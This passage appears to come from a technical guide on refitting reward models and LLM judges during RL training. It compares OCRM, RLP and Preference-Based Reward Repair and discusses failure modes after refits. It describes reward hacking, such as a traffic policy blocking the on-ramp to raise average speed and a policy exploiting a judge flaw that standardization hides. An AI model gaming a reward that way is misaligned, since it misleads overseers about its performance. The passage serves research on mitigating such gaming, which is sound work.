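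The experiments used a large gold reward model in place of human raters. Every 100,000 samples, the researchers retrained the reward model and moved the KL penalty's reference point from the base policy to the current one. They compared this with a fixed reward model and with Reward Learning on Policy (RLP), which updates the reward model on the current policy's outputs using synthetic labels. The table gives the share of outputs that the gold model preferred to a reference response.

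| Policy and task | Before RL | Fixed reward model | RLP | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 17.8% | 62.9% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 28.1% | 47.3% | – | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries (GRPO) | 27.5% | 64.9% | – | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 31.6% | 80.5% | 72.8% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.5% | 21.3% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 39.3% | 66.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |

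RLP did worse than a fixed reward model in three of four tests. The researchers wrote their own version because they found no public code, so the comparison may be unfair to RLP. But RLP's labels are synthetic, and refitting on the current policy's outputs can correct the reward only if the new labels contain information the old reward model lacked.

The gains from OCRM probably have little to do with reweighting. To control the noise, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, so even a pair a million times more likely under the current policy than under the base policy gets only 1.014 times the weight. In an ablation with Pythia 1B, changing only the KL reference and keeping the original reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Full OCRM reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Most of the two-stage gain therefore came from letting the policy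 drift further, though each of these win rates comes from one run. A weaker KL penalty alone also helped, but not as much as OCRM.

If the policy has already learned to exploit the reward, moving the KL reference to the current policy makes the penalty hold it near the exploit. The base policy remains a safer reference until an audit has confirmed that the current policy's outputs have improved.

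### Learning a correction from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, train a network g to correct an existing reward, so that the new reward is the old one plus g. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Sample its behaviour and that of a fixed reference policy.
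3. Ask which of the two is better, for many pairs.
4. Refit g on all the comparisons so far, and return to step 1.

Several corrections can usually fit the same comparisons. Suppose the old reward gives 0.9 to the worse of two outputs and 0.6 to the better one. Lowering the 0.9 or raising the 0.6 would fix the order, but raising the 0.6 might overrate that output. PBRR penalizes any correction to the better output of a misranked pair, so the fit mostly lowers the reward of the worse one. It also penalizes corrections to pairs that the old reward already ranks correctly. Both penalties fade over the rounds in case the old reward was too low instead of too high.

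The researchers tested PBRR on four simulated control tasks known for reward hacking: pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and a small grid world. In each, the reward left out or misspecified something important. The traffic reward, for instance, was average speed, and the policy learned to block the on-ramp. After two refits, PBRR did better than every alternative on three tasks, and on traffic it matched a baseline that learned a new reward online from comparisons. PBRR did well even when the reference policy was random.

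These results may not carry over to LLM judges. The tasks are much smaller, the comparisons came from the simulators' true rewards, and PBRR trains a new policy each round, which takes a lot of compute for a language model. However, a developer refitting a judge on comparisons between current and base-policy outputs could easily adopt PBRR's asymmetric correction by penalizing changes that raise scores.

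Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the comparisons are noise-free and that the repaired reward agrees with all of them. A developer using human raters can't count on either assumption.

### What can go wrong after a refit

Every refit changes the reward that the policy is trained to maximize. In the control tasks, methods that refit the reward without PBRR's safeguards often oscillated or got worse as comparisons accumulated. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to small changes in the reward that caused large changes in the policy. More labels therefore don't guarantee a better policy, and a developer can't tell which round produced the best policy without labeling outputs from each round.

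A refit also makes the learning curve discontinuous. If a new map lowers the average calibrated score from 0.70 to 0.52, the plot shows a sudden drop even though the policy is the same. Scoring one fixed set of outputs with both maps separates the effect of the new map from changes in the policy. It also shows how many advantages changed sign, which is a better measure of how much the refit will affect training than the change in average score.

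Running standardization can hide drift in a judge's scores. Some training code subtracts a running mean from every reward and divides by a running standard deviation. If a judge's average score rises from 0.5 to 0.8 because the policy has learned to exploit a flaw in the judge, the standardized average stays close to zero. Logging the raw and calibrated scores before standardization keeps the rise visible.

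The running mean also takes time to adjust after a refit. Suppose it keeps 99% of its old value at each step, and a refit lowers every score by 0.2. The mean starts 0.2 too high and is still 0.07 too high after 100 steps, the full length of Agnihotri and Kapoor's run. If the algorithm doesn't subtract a group mean, most responses get negative advantages during that time, including many good ones. Resetting the running statistics at each refit avoids this.

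Repeated refits can flatten the calibration map, which slows or stops learning. This happens because, as training pushes scores towards the top of the scale, the new labels cover a narrower range and good and bad outputs get the same scores. A rising share of groups with tied rewards is an early sign. At that point the developer needs a new rubric or a different judge rather than another refit.

A repaired reward may also fail when training runs longer than the developer has tested. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on PBRR's final rewards for longer than they had during the repairs. Performance held or improved on the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse on the insulin task. A developer who plans to keep training after the last refit needs to reserve labels to audit the final policy.
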